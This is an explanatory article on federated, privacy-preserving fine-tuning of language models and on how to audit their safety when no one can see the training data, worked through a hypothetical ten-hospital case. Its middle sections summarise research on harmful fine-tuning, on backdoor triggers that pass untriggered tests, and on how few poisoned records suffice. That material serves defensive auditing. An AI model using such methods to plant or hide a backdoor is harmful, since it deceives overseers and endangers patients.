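# Federated and private fine-tuning, and how to audit the safety of models trained on data no auditor can see

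## What private fine-tuning is and what it hides from whom

Private fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on records that their holders are not allowed or not willing to show to anyone else. A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most current models have billions of them. Fine-tuning adjusts them again using a smaller, more specialised dataset. A hospital that wants an assistant to draft good discharge letters has to train it on discharge letters, and those letters cannot leave the hospital. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes medical records as a classic example of the problem, because there may be many patients, but their records are spread across a large number of health systems that cannot easily pool them.

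Over the past decade, researchers have developed several techniques that let the training go ahead anyway. Federated learning leaves each dataset with its holder and sends the model to them. Secure aggregation, differential privacy and trusted hardware close privacy gaps that remain. These techniques protect the people in the records, but they also hinder safety auditors, who check whether the finished model might do harm and would normally start by reading the training data.

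In the invented example used here, ten hospitals want to fine-tune an open-weight assistant (a model whose parameters anyone may download) with 8 billion parameters. Each hospital holds 10,000 records. The organisers know seven of the hospitals well, but nobody can vouch for the other three. Each hospital is called a client. The coordinator, which many papers call the server, sends out the shared model and merges what the clients send back.

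### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

At each step of training, the training program shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss), and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters, so it produces a second model as large as the first. For the hospitals' assistant, at two bytes per parameter, each copy sent is 16 gigabytes.

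Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a far smaller object. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains only an addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, large rectangular grids of numbers. Take one such matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that an input x which used to produce W₀x now produces

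W₀x + BAx

The trainer picks the rank r, which is a small number. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 1/128 as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues set r to 4, adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, and cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They report quality equal to or better than full fine-tuning on the models they tried.

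The LoRA adapter, the trained pair of matrices, contains every change fine-tuning made to the model. This helps auditors, because anyone who holds the adapter can switch it off and compare the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions. Some operators add BA into W₀ and ship only the merged weights, but if the original model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the difference.

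### One round of federated averaging

The name federated learning and its standard method both come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

1. The coordinator picks the clients that will take part and sends each of them the current shared model. If the clients train an adapter, only B and A have to travel, since every client already has the original.
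2. Each client trains that model on its own records, for one pass through them or several.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference is its update. It sends the update to the coordinator, along with the number of records behind it.
4. The coordinator takes a weighted mean of the updates, adds it to the shared model, and begins the next round.

As a formula, with wₜ for the shared parameters in round t, Δₖ for the update of client k, nₖ for that client's number of records and n for the total over all the clients in the round:

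wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

McMahan and colleagues have the clients return whole models instead of differences, but the result is the same because the weights nₖ / n add up to 1.

Each of the ten hospitals has 10,000 records, so each has a weight of 10%. Suppose seven hospitals move a certain parameter up by 0.02 and the three unvouched ones move it down by 0.03. The shared parameter then rises by 0.7 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.005, about a third of the 0.014 it would have risen if the three had sent zeros. The weights also depend on record counts that the hospitals report themselves, which the coordinator cannot check because it cannot see the records. A hospital that claims 30,000 records when it has 10,000 raises its weight from 10% to 25%.

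Averaging clients' models approximates ordinary training on their pooled data. The match is exact if each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, because the weighted mean of those steps is the step that ordinary training would take. With more local work between rounds the match is only approximate, but McMahan and colleagues accept this because the extra work cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging also works much better when the models share a starting point. They trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either original network. Clients who fine-tune a common base model already share a starting point.

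Adapters complicate averaging slightly, because the mean of the products BA is not the product of the means. If one client ends with B = 1 and A = 1 and another with B = 3 and A = 3, the products average to 5, while the averaged factors multiply to 4. Clients can avoid this discrepancy by sharing one fixed A and training only B.

McMahan and colleagues concede that clients still have to place some trust in the coordinator, because it receives every update and an update can leak the data behind it. They also recommend that updates be short-lived, since the coordinator has no reason to keep one after applying it. This is sound privacy practice, but it also means that an auditor who arrives after training may find no trace of what any single hospital contributed.

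### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

The coordinator doesn't need to see any individual update, because the formula uses only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol based on this observation. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

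In a simple example, three hospitals, North, East and South, train a model with one parameter, so each update is a single number. North's update is 12, East's is 7 and South's is 20. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a mask: 58 for North and East, 31 for North and South, and 74 for East and South. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 101 becomes 1 and −85 becomes 15.

| Hospital | Its update | Masks | What it sends |
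|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | +58, +31 | 1 |
| East | 7 | −58, +74 | 23 |
| South | 20 | −31, −74 | 15 |
| Sum | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The coordinator receives 1, 23 and 15, adds them, and gets the correct total of 39. It can't infer North's 12 from the 1 it received, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. For a weighted mean, each hospital multiplies its update by its record count, then masks both the product and the count. The coordinator divides the sum of the products by the sum of the counts. Real updates have millions of entries, so each pair of hospitals agrees only on a short random seed and expands it into a mask of the right length. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the three-client case with seeds this way.

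If South's connection fails after the masks are in place, its masks no longer cancel, and the coordinator gets 1 + 23 = 24 instead of 19, the true sum of the remaining two values. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client split its secrets into shares and give them to the other clients, so that a large enough group (more than half of the clients, in the mildest setting) can rebuild a missing client's masks. But a coordinator could then declare South lost, collect the shares, and unmask a message from South that was merely late. To prevent this, each client adds another mask of its own, and honest clients release shares for one of a client's two masks but never for both.

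The sum itself remains visible, so North and East can pool their numbers, subtract them from the sum, and work out that South sent 20. With ten hospitals, nine would have to pool their numbers to work out the tenth's. The 2016 protocol also assumes that all clients follow the rules, and it cannot tell a sensible update from a malicious one. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that masking lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that a coordinator without validation data will have trouble noticing.

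The work required depends on the number of clients. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, but ten thousand phones form almost 50 million. Later protocols connect each client to only a few neighbours. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that the coordinator's work then grows with N log N instead of N², where N is the number of clients.

### Differential privacy, and the question of whose

Secure aggregation protects the inputs to the merged model, but the model itself may still reproduce text from its training records. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from a British government unit that advises on data and AI, calls these two concerns input privacy and output privacy, and names differential privacy as the most comprehensive approach to output privacy.

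Differential privacy is a promise about a training procedure: leaving one unit of data out would have changed the result very little. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the usual definition. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ by one unit. Then for every set S of possible results,

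Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome that had a 1% chance without your record has at most a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the formal guarantee is rather weak, although real attacks may achieve much less than the bound permits.

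The standard recipe comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) restates it in nearly the same form ten years later. At each step the training program computes a separate gradient g for every record in the batch and clips it to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 is scaled down to length 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, divides by the batch size, and takes the step. Clipping has to come before the noise because nothing else limits how much one unusual record can change the model, and without a limit nobody could say how much noise is enough. Each step uses some of the privacy budget. An accounting procedure tracks the total, which the trainer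 reports as ε.

An auditor who reads "ε = 1" in a report needs to know what unit it protects. Under record-level protection, neighbouring datasets differ by one record, which suits a dataset in which each person appears once. But in a well-known collection of Enron Corporation emails, Chua and colleagues found a median of 2 records per sender, a mean of 13.2, and one sender with 5,049. The simplest bound for somebody with k records is k times ε. By this bound, a patient with 20 notes in a dataset trained at ε = 1 gets ε = 20, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of nearly 500 million depending on whether those notes are included. That is no meaningful protection, though tighter calculations exist for this training method, and Chua and colleagues use them. They also make the person the unit, so that neighbouring datasets differ by everything one person wrote.

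Client-level protection extends the unit of protection to the whole client. The training program clips each client's complete update and adds noise to the sum, so that the result would look much the same if any one client had not taken part. This is nearly the same as protecting a person when the client is a phone, but for a hospital with 10,000 records it means hiding the influence of all of them at once. Noise with standard deviation C in the sum shrinks to C/10,000 in an average over 10,000 phones, but only to C/10 in an average over ten hospitals. Ten hospitals can therefore hardly get meaningful client-level protection without adding too much noise to the average, and will probably settle for protecting records or patients.

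Even protecting a person can make a model much worse at predicting text. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with LoRA, using at most ten emails per sender. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On book summaries, with each book as the protected unit, the same three settings gave 25.6, 27.0 and 27.3, so the effect of privacy depends heavily on the data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, has published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy.

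### Commitments, proofs and trusted hardware

Two further tools are meant to convince an outsider without revealing the data or weights. A commitment is a short digest of a dataset or a set of weights that the holder publishes. It does not reveal the contents, but the holder cannot swap them later without being detected. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the hidden data or weights is true and reveals nothing else. For instance, it can show that a certain adapter results from running a certain program on the committed dataset.

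Trusted hardware is a processor feature that runs a program in memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which program it ran. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues suggested using such hardware for one step of their protocol, the initial key exchange, where clients otherwise have to trust the coordinator to be honest.

### A few institutions or millions of phones

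A European Union (2025) report for data protection specialists divides federated learning by type of client. In cross-device learning, the clients are many devices, such as phones and watches, each holding a little data from one owner. In cross-silo learning, they are a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, each holding a lot of data.

The difference determines what an auditor can expect. Bonawitz and colleagues imagine a round that draws 10,000 phones out of 10 million. The phone owners don't sign contracts, keep logs or answer questions, and the same phone may never be selected again. The ten hospitals take part in every round under their own names, and they have legal departments and staff who can run a check on the records and report the result. But each hospital also carries a tenth of the weight in a round, compared with about one ten-thousandth for each phone.

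Three American nuclear weapons laboratories have built a real model of the institutional type. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a shared prototype named Chandler on data that stayed at each site. After every training phase, NVIDIA's open-source program NVFlare collected the updated weights, averaged them into one model and sent that model back out. The laboratories exchanged only weights. A single memorandum of understanding between the executives who run the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme at the three sites permitted the exchange and covers both data management and the transfer of weights.

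*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the team trained Meta's open Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They mostly used continued pretraining, which is further next-word prediction on new documents. This changed the full weights, so a copy of the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes. For a fair test, the team split about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of public scientific papers among the three sites. Federated training of the 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours over eight rounds, compared with 45 hours for one model trained on all the data in one place. The federated run of the largest model was still unfinished. Another dataset contains actual laboratory documents, with about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the initial set.

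Neither account mentions secure aggregation or differential privacy. According to the published description, a server at Sandia receives each laboratory's weights in readable form, and the laboratories rely on a signed agreement for the protection that strangers would need from cryptography. Sandia Lab News lists preventing the model from memorising or replicating the data as one of the tasks for further research. An arrangement like this may be adequate for three laboratories that answer to the same government agency, but it would be risky for ten hospitals if nobody knew whether three of them could be trusted.

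### What an auditor normally has, and what is left

An auditor of an ordinary fine-tuned model can examine its training data, training record, behaviour and internals. The data may contain the examples that caused an unwanted behaviour, and reading them is often the quickest way to find it. The training record includes the code, settings, checkpoints and logs, which the auditor can use to check that the model came from the data and process its makers describe. The auditor can test the model's behaviour by asking it questions, including adversarial ones. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights and to the activity inside the model as it answers, the auditor can also search for things the questions have not revealed.

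Private fine-tuning removes the data from this list and leaves a less complete record of training. The other two can stay available, since the owner can still hand over the finished weights. The European Union's report credits federated learning with better "accountability and auditability", by which it means each data holder's oversight of how its own personal data is used. On the quality of the training data, the same report says that nobody can check the data as a whole or compare one source with another, and that judging a source's credibility may be difficult. Federated learning may well help a hospital's data protection officer, but it makes the work harder for the person who has to say whether the assistant is safe.

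The table covers the case where the participants follow the protocol and the auditor gets the finished weights, though the owner can refuse to provide them.

| Arrangement | The coordinator sees | The other clients see | An outside auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records pooled in one place | Every record and the whole run | The finished model, if they receive it | The model, and any records and logs that the holders may lawfully disclose |
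| Federated averaging alone | Every client's update, but no records | The shared model in each round | The model, and single updates only if the coordinator kept them |
| Federated averaging with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The shared model, from which each can work out the combined update of the rest | The model and the sums, but no single update |
| Record-level differential privacy, applied by each client | Every client's update, with noise in it | The shared model, with noise in it | The same as under federated averaging, plus a stated ε that the auditor cannot confirm from the model |
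| Client-level differential privacy, applied by the coordinator | Every client's update before the noise, unless secure aggregation masks it | The shared model, with noise in it | The model and a stated ε; the noise blurs each client's influence |
| Merging inside trusted hardware | Encrypted updates and the merged model | The shared model and an attestation | The model and an attestation of which program did the merging |
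| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, added to any of these | Digests and proofs on top of what it saw before | Digests and proofs, if published | That the proven statement holds for the committed data, but not what the data contain |

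## What training data that nobody inspects can do to a model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals. An auditor who cannot read the hospitals' records therefore has to estimate how much damage they could have done before deciding what to check. The estimate depends on the kind of data. Ordinary records can weaken refusals by accident. Openly harmful examples, in which an assistant answers dangerous requests, can remove refusals almost completely. Backdoors are harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

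### Accidental damage from ordinary data

The concern about harmless data began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested two chat models before and after training. The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. One training pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised that rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

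Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so two hospitals with equally harmless records could damage a model to different degrees.

A more recent test showed no sign of the damage that Qi and colleagues found. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples, again for one pass, and then gave each model 100 harmful requests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters refused 82% of them before the training and 95% after it. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 100% before and 99% after. The scoring was crude, since a program counted any answer with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm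 sorry" as a refusal.

Training on harmless data can still make a model less safe. Li and colleagues also reproduced an attack that deliberately overtrains a model on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. The Llama model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%, and the Qwen model's fell from 100% to 22%. An auditor who read those ten pairs would have found nothing wrong with them, although nobody would train a hospital assistant that way by accident.

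### Why results on harmless data disagree

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices in how researchers train and test models. The team, at Canada's National Research Council, used LoRA to fine-tune four open models on harmless tasks whose answers a program can check. This let them pick the version of each model that did each task best, which is the one a practitioner would probably use. They asked each chosen version 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage judged harmful.

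| Model | Before fine-tuning | After school maths | After science reasoning | After multiple-choice science | After yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama, the closest match to the hospitals' assistant, moved by less than three percentage points in either direction. The smaller Qwen model became much safer on three tasks and appeared far more dangerous on the multiple-choice one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at the answers and found that most of this apparent danger was a labelling error. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, often even to harmful questions, and Llama Guard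 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Hospitals that trained an assistant to return bare diagnosis codes could get the same false alarm.

The result also depends on the number of training passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first pass or two and then fell, but they cannot yet explain why. Qi and colleagues stopped after one pass in their main experiment, which may account for part of the damage they measured. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also stopped after one pass and saw an improvement.

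A model's safety score also depends on the test questions, so it means little unless the reader knows what they were. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama looked much safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In Li and colleagues' baseline tests, the untouched 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 82% of one set of harmful requests, 74% of another, and at most 2% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusals).

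Finally, a model can respond safely without refusing. It can answer a dangerous question by explaining the danger, which one judge will count as compliance and another as a safe answer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on Alpaca, its compliance score rose between the first and fifth passes while its harmfulness score fell.

So the 2023 result shows that accidental damage can happen, but it is a poor predictor of how much will happen to a particular model. The 2026 measurements cover only small models, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English. None of the datasets consisted of clinical records.

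### Openly harmful examples

The evidence is much more consistent for openly harmful examples. Qi and colleagues trained their two models for five passes on only harmful requests with harmful answers. Ten examples raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%. The models also complied with harmful requests quite unlike those in the training examples.

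Newer models are mostly no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With LoRA, 13 harmful examples were enough to make three of them markedly less safe, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Google's Gemma 2 resisted, but a different training method broke its safeguards. The choice of base model therefore affects the risk, but an auditor would need a test of that exact model and training method before relying on the model's resistance.

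In a real federation, harmful examples would be mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues came closer to this case by using harmful question-and-answer pairs for 250 of the 5,000 training examples (5%). After training, the Llama model refused only 4% of harmful requests and the Qwen model 6%. They report these results as attack success rates of 96% and 94%, which are 100% minus the refusal rates.

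The effect of harmful examples depends on what else is in the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate was 91.8%. Adding 100 examples of proper refusals reduced the rate to 23.0%. Discharge letters contain no refusals, so they can't be expected to offer the same protection.

A collapse on this scale is easy to detect, because the finished model will answer most of a few hundred harmful requests. An auditor who cannot see the training data loses a useful check, but that check can miss examples that make a model harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained the models to put obedience first. These raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat when the test requests came with the same opening instruction as the examples. None of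 the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten.

### Backdoors that an ordinary test does not find

Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by training it to answer harmful requests when three particular words followed them and to refuse otherwise. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the three words and 4.2% without them, not far above the original model's 1.8%. An auditor who tested only requests without the words would probably have passed the model.

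Backdoors are easier to plant in some models than in others. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, 20 of 440 training examples contained a trigger. After training, the Llama model complied with 82% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and the Qwen model with 56%, and neither complied with any that lacked it. In another experiment, on models that operate a computer, they could not plant a backdoor effectively with LoRA and had to retrain all the parameters. Other researchers have planted backdoors through LoRA in larger models, and in a federation much like the hospitals', so adapters can't be relied on to keep a model safe.

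*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that every client is honest and that poisoned examples reach clients through outside data, such as crowd-sourced or third-party collections. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models on question-answering datasets over 100 rounds. The paper measures attack success as the share of triggered questions to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so the figures aren't comparable with refusal rates.

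When poisoned examples were spread evenly over all ten clients, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time if they made up 2% of the data, and about 95% of the time if they made up 6% or more. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell. The trigger could be a nonsense string or a common word such as "Firstly", and Zhao and colleagues mention that it could also be a distinctive format in medical records. A search for odd-looking strings would therefore miss some triggers, even if somebody were allowed to run it on the training data.

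Concentrating the poison in fewer clients made it less effective. Zhao and colleagues held the poisoned share at 10%, apparently of each affected client's own data, and varied the number of affected clients. Attack success was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. Poison spread evenly across clients was more effective than in either case, with only 2% of the total data poisoned.

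They explain the effect by splitting the update of an affected client k into parts:

Δₖ ≈ (1 − λ) · Δₖ(task) + λ · Δₖ(backdoor) + noise

Here λ is the weight of the poisoned examples in the update. The backdoor parts from different clients point in nearly the same direction, so they add up when the coordinator averages the updates. To measure the result, Zhao and colleagues take P, the part of the merged update Δ that lies along this shared direction, and compare its squared length with that of the remainder:

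signal-to-noise ratio = ‖P‖² / ‖Δ − P‖²

The ratio rises quickly in the early rounds, peaks, and then falls. Once the model has learned the trigger, the poisoned examples produce little loss and almost no gradient, so the affected clients' updates look much like the other clients'. A coordinator who kept only the last few rounds of updates might have nothing suspicious to show an auditor. The ratio can't serve as an alarm because computing it requires knowing which clients are affected.

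Zhao and colleagues tested three defences against this threat. Krum, which filters updates by how they cluster, and FreqFed, which analyses their frequency components, kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. They reduced accuracy by one or two percentage points on average. With FoundationFL, which combines the clients' updates with synthetic ones, attack success rose as it did with no defence. All three failed once most clients were affected. These results are still more encouraging than the paper's abstract, which describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective.

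### Whether the number or the share matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025; UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities) found that adding clean data did not protect models from poisoning, so the common practice of expressing poisoning as a percentage can mislead. Its main experiments covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

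The same team then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, which is as many records as the ten hospitals have combined. For a given number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

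The figure of 250 poisoned records comes from pretraining and one simple behaviour, so it doesn't show that 250 will compromise every fine-tuned model. In fine-tuning, the number needed depended on where the poisoned examples appeared in the data. Twenty were enough at the beginning, but a successful attack took about 100 or more at the end. Long training on clean data after the poison reduced attack success to almost zero, so a backdoor from an early round may not survive in the finished model. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more examples. For instance, a backdoor that produces subtly wrong drug doses for one type of patient might be harder to plant than one that produces gibberish.

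Souly and colleagues did not train across several clients. Zhao and colleagues did, but the number of poisoned examples rose with the poisoned share, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The attack that failed with one affected client suggests that averaging can offer some protection against a backdoor from a single source. The amount of protection probably depends on how long clients train locally before averaging. If each client takes only one step, averaging matches pooled training, and the number of poisoned records should matter much as it did for Souly and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' clients made a full pass over their data in every round, and neither study shows whether the number of poisoned records needed stays nearly constant with that much local training.

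### What to assume about the hospitals' records

When checking for accidental damage, the auditor may assume that fine-tuning has changed refusals by an unknown amount, possibly for the better. A few percentage points would be a reasonable first guess for an 8-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter and sensible training settings, but the results of Qi and colleagues are a reason to allow for a much larger change. A hospital's assurance that it used only ordinary discharge letters doesn't establish how large the change was, so the auditor has to put the same questions to the original model and the finished assistant and compare their refusals.

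For openly harmful examples, the auditor should assume that any of the three unvouched-for hospitals holds enough records to do serious damage. Li and colleagues tested a share of 5%, which would be 5,000 of the 100,000 records, or one in six of the records at those three hospitals. Fewer might be enough, since 5% was only 250 examples in their test, but nobody has shown that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows when the harmful examples have no trigger. If the damage is general, testing the finished model will reveal it.

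It would be prudent to be more pessimistic about backdoors and plan for a few hundred poisoned records. A promise that at least 99% of the data is clean should not reassure anyone, because it allows up to 1,000 poisoned records out of 100,000. Even partial access to the records would help less than it seems to. If 250 of the 100,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 78% of the time. If one hospital held all 250, a sample of 100 from that hospital would miss them only 8% of the time, but the auditor would have to pick the right hospital and recognise a poisoned record on reading it.

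Zhao and colleagues' attack failed when one client in ten was affected and mostly worked when four in ten were, so three affected hospitals in ten falls between the two results. Krum and FreqFed both worked at that proportion, but these filters must compare individual updates, which secure aggregation normally hides. More than three hospitals could be affected even if the other seven are known to be honest, because every client in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was honest. If all ten hospitals bought example letters from the same supplier, or used the same outside service to rewrite their records for training, one compromised source could reach all of them. Krum and FreqFed would then face a majority of affected clients, a condition under which both failed. The auditor can ask each hospital where its training examples came from without seeing any patient records.

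## Deciding what the audit must show and what the law requires

Nobody can check whether a model is safe until someone has defined what would count as unsafe. An auditor therefore starts by writing down claims about the model that evidence could prove false. When the training data is private, it is best to write these claims before training begins, because the auditor will need digests, logs and retained datasets that are easy to arrange in advance and often impossible to recreate later.

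An audit that covers every step from the patient records to the doctor's screen has to support four claims: the data met a stated rule, the training followed the declared procedure, the model behaves within stated limits, and the model in service is the one the auditor examined. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) divides the work in a similar way and also requires evidence that each stage's input is exactly the previous stage's output.

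### The hospital case and its four claims

The ten hospitals are all in the European Union and have set up a joint company to own the assistant. The assistant will draft discharge letters from patients' notes and suggest the drug doses to put in them. Each record pairs one patient's notes with the letter a doctor wrote. A university computing centre is the coordinator. A software contractor is the trainer, meaning it wrote the program every hospital runs. It will also package the result and operate the finished service. In each of the ten training rounds, every hospital makes one pass over its 10,000 records.

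The joint company has hired an auditor, who will receive the base model, the adapter and the training program, but no patient records. The auditor and the company agree on these claims:

1. Data: every training record comes from the hospital's own archive and dates from 2019 to 2025. No outside firm supplied or rewrote any of it. Every record passed the agreed screening program, and each hospital published a digest of its dataset before the first round.
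2. Training: the hospitals started from the named base model and ran the agreed program on those datasets for ten rounds, with a weight of 10% each. The result was the adapter whose digest the coordinator published.
3. Behaviour: on 2,000 harmful requests that only the auditor has seen, the assistant's rate of harmful answers is at most two percentage points above the base model's. Fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, with 95% confidence.
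4. Service: the assistant that doctors use runs that base model and that adapter, with the same instructions and filters as in the audit. The contractor reports any change before making it.

The first claim avoids phrases such as "high-quality data", which two honest people could apply differently. The dose limit in the third claim determines how much testing the auditor must do. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the auditor needs about 3,000 test letters without a dangerous dose. After a single failure, the auditor would need a larger test or a weaker claim.

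Any of the parties might lie or make a mistake, and each sees only part of the evidence.

| Claim | Who might lie or err | What each may see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A hospital may include forbidden records, knowingly or not. The contractor's screening program may have a bug. The auditor may accept a rule that is too weak. | Each hospital sees its own records. The coordinator, contractor and auditor see digests, counts and screening results. |
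| Training | A hospital may alter its update. The coordinator may drop a hospital or change its weight. The contractor may send out a different program. The auditor may misread the logs. | Each hospital sees its own run and the shared model. The coordinator sees the updates or only their sum. The contractor sees the program and settings. The auditor sees the program, the digests and any surviving logs. |
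| Behaviour | The contractor may train the model on leaked test questions. A hospital or the coordinator may have leaked them. The auditor may ask easy questions or grade the answers badly. | All four may see the finished model. Only the auditor sees the test questions beforehand. |
| Service | The contractor may swap the model or edit its instructions. A hospital may alter a local copy. The coordinator may release the wrong adapter. The auditor may test a copy that the doctors never use. | The contractor sees the running system. The hospitals see its answers. The coordinator sees the adapter it released. The auditor sees whatever access the contract provides. |

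NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes a scheme in which every participant adds a little noise to its update, and the merged model gets its differential privacy only if each of them does so correctly. A hospital that misconfigures the noise by mistake can weaken the guarantee as much as one that leaves it out on purpose. A signed statement would make the second hospital answerable, but it wouldn't reveal the first hospital's mistake, because that hospital would sign in good faith. An auditor would have to check the noise itself to catch both.

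### Why evidence for one claim does not establish another

Even if the auditor had perfect evidence for the training claim, from a zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware, that evidence would be equally valid if 250 of the committed records were poisoned, because the program processes a poisoned record like any other.

A hospital could screen one folder and train on another, so the auditor needs the digest in the data claim to match the digest of what the training program read. Even when the digests match, training on the screened data may make the model less safe, as happened with two chat models that Qi and colleagues trained on everyday instructions.

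Good behaviour in tests doesn't show that the data were clean, either. An auditor who tested the same team's backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo without its trigger would have got a satisfactory result for the behaviour claim and seen no sign that the data claim was false.

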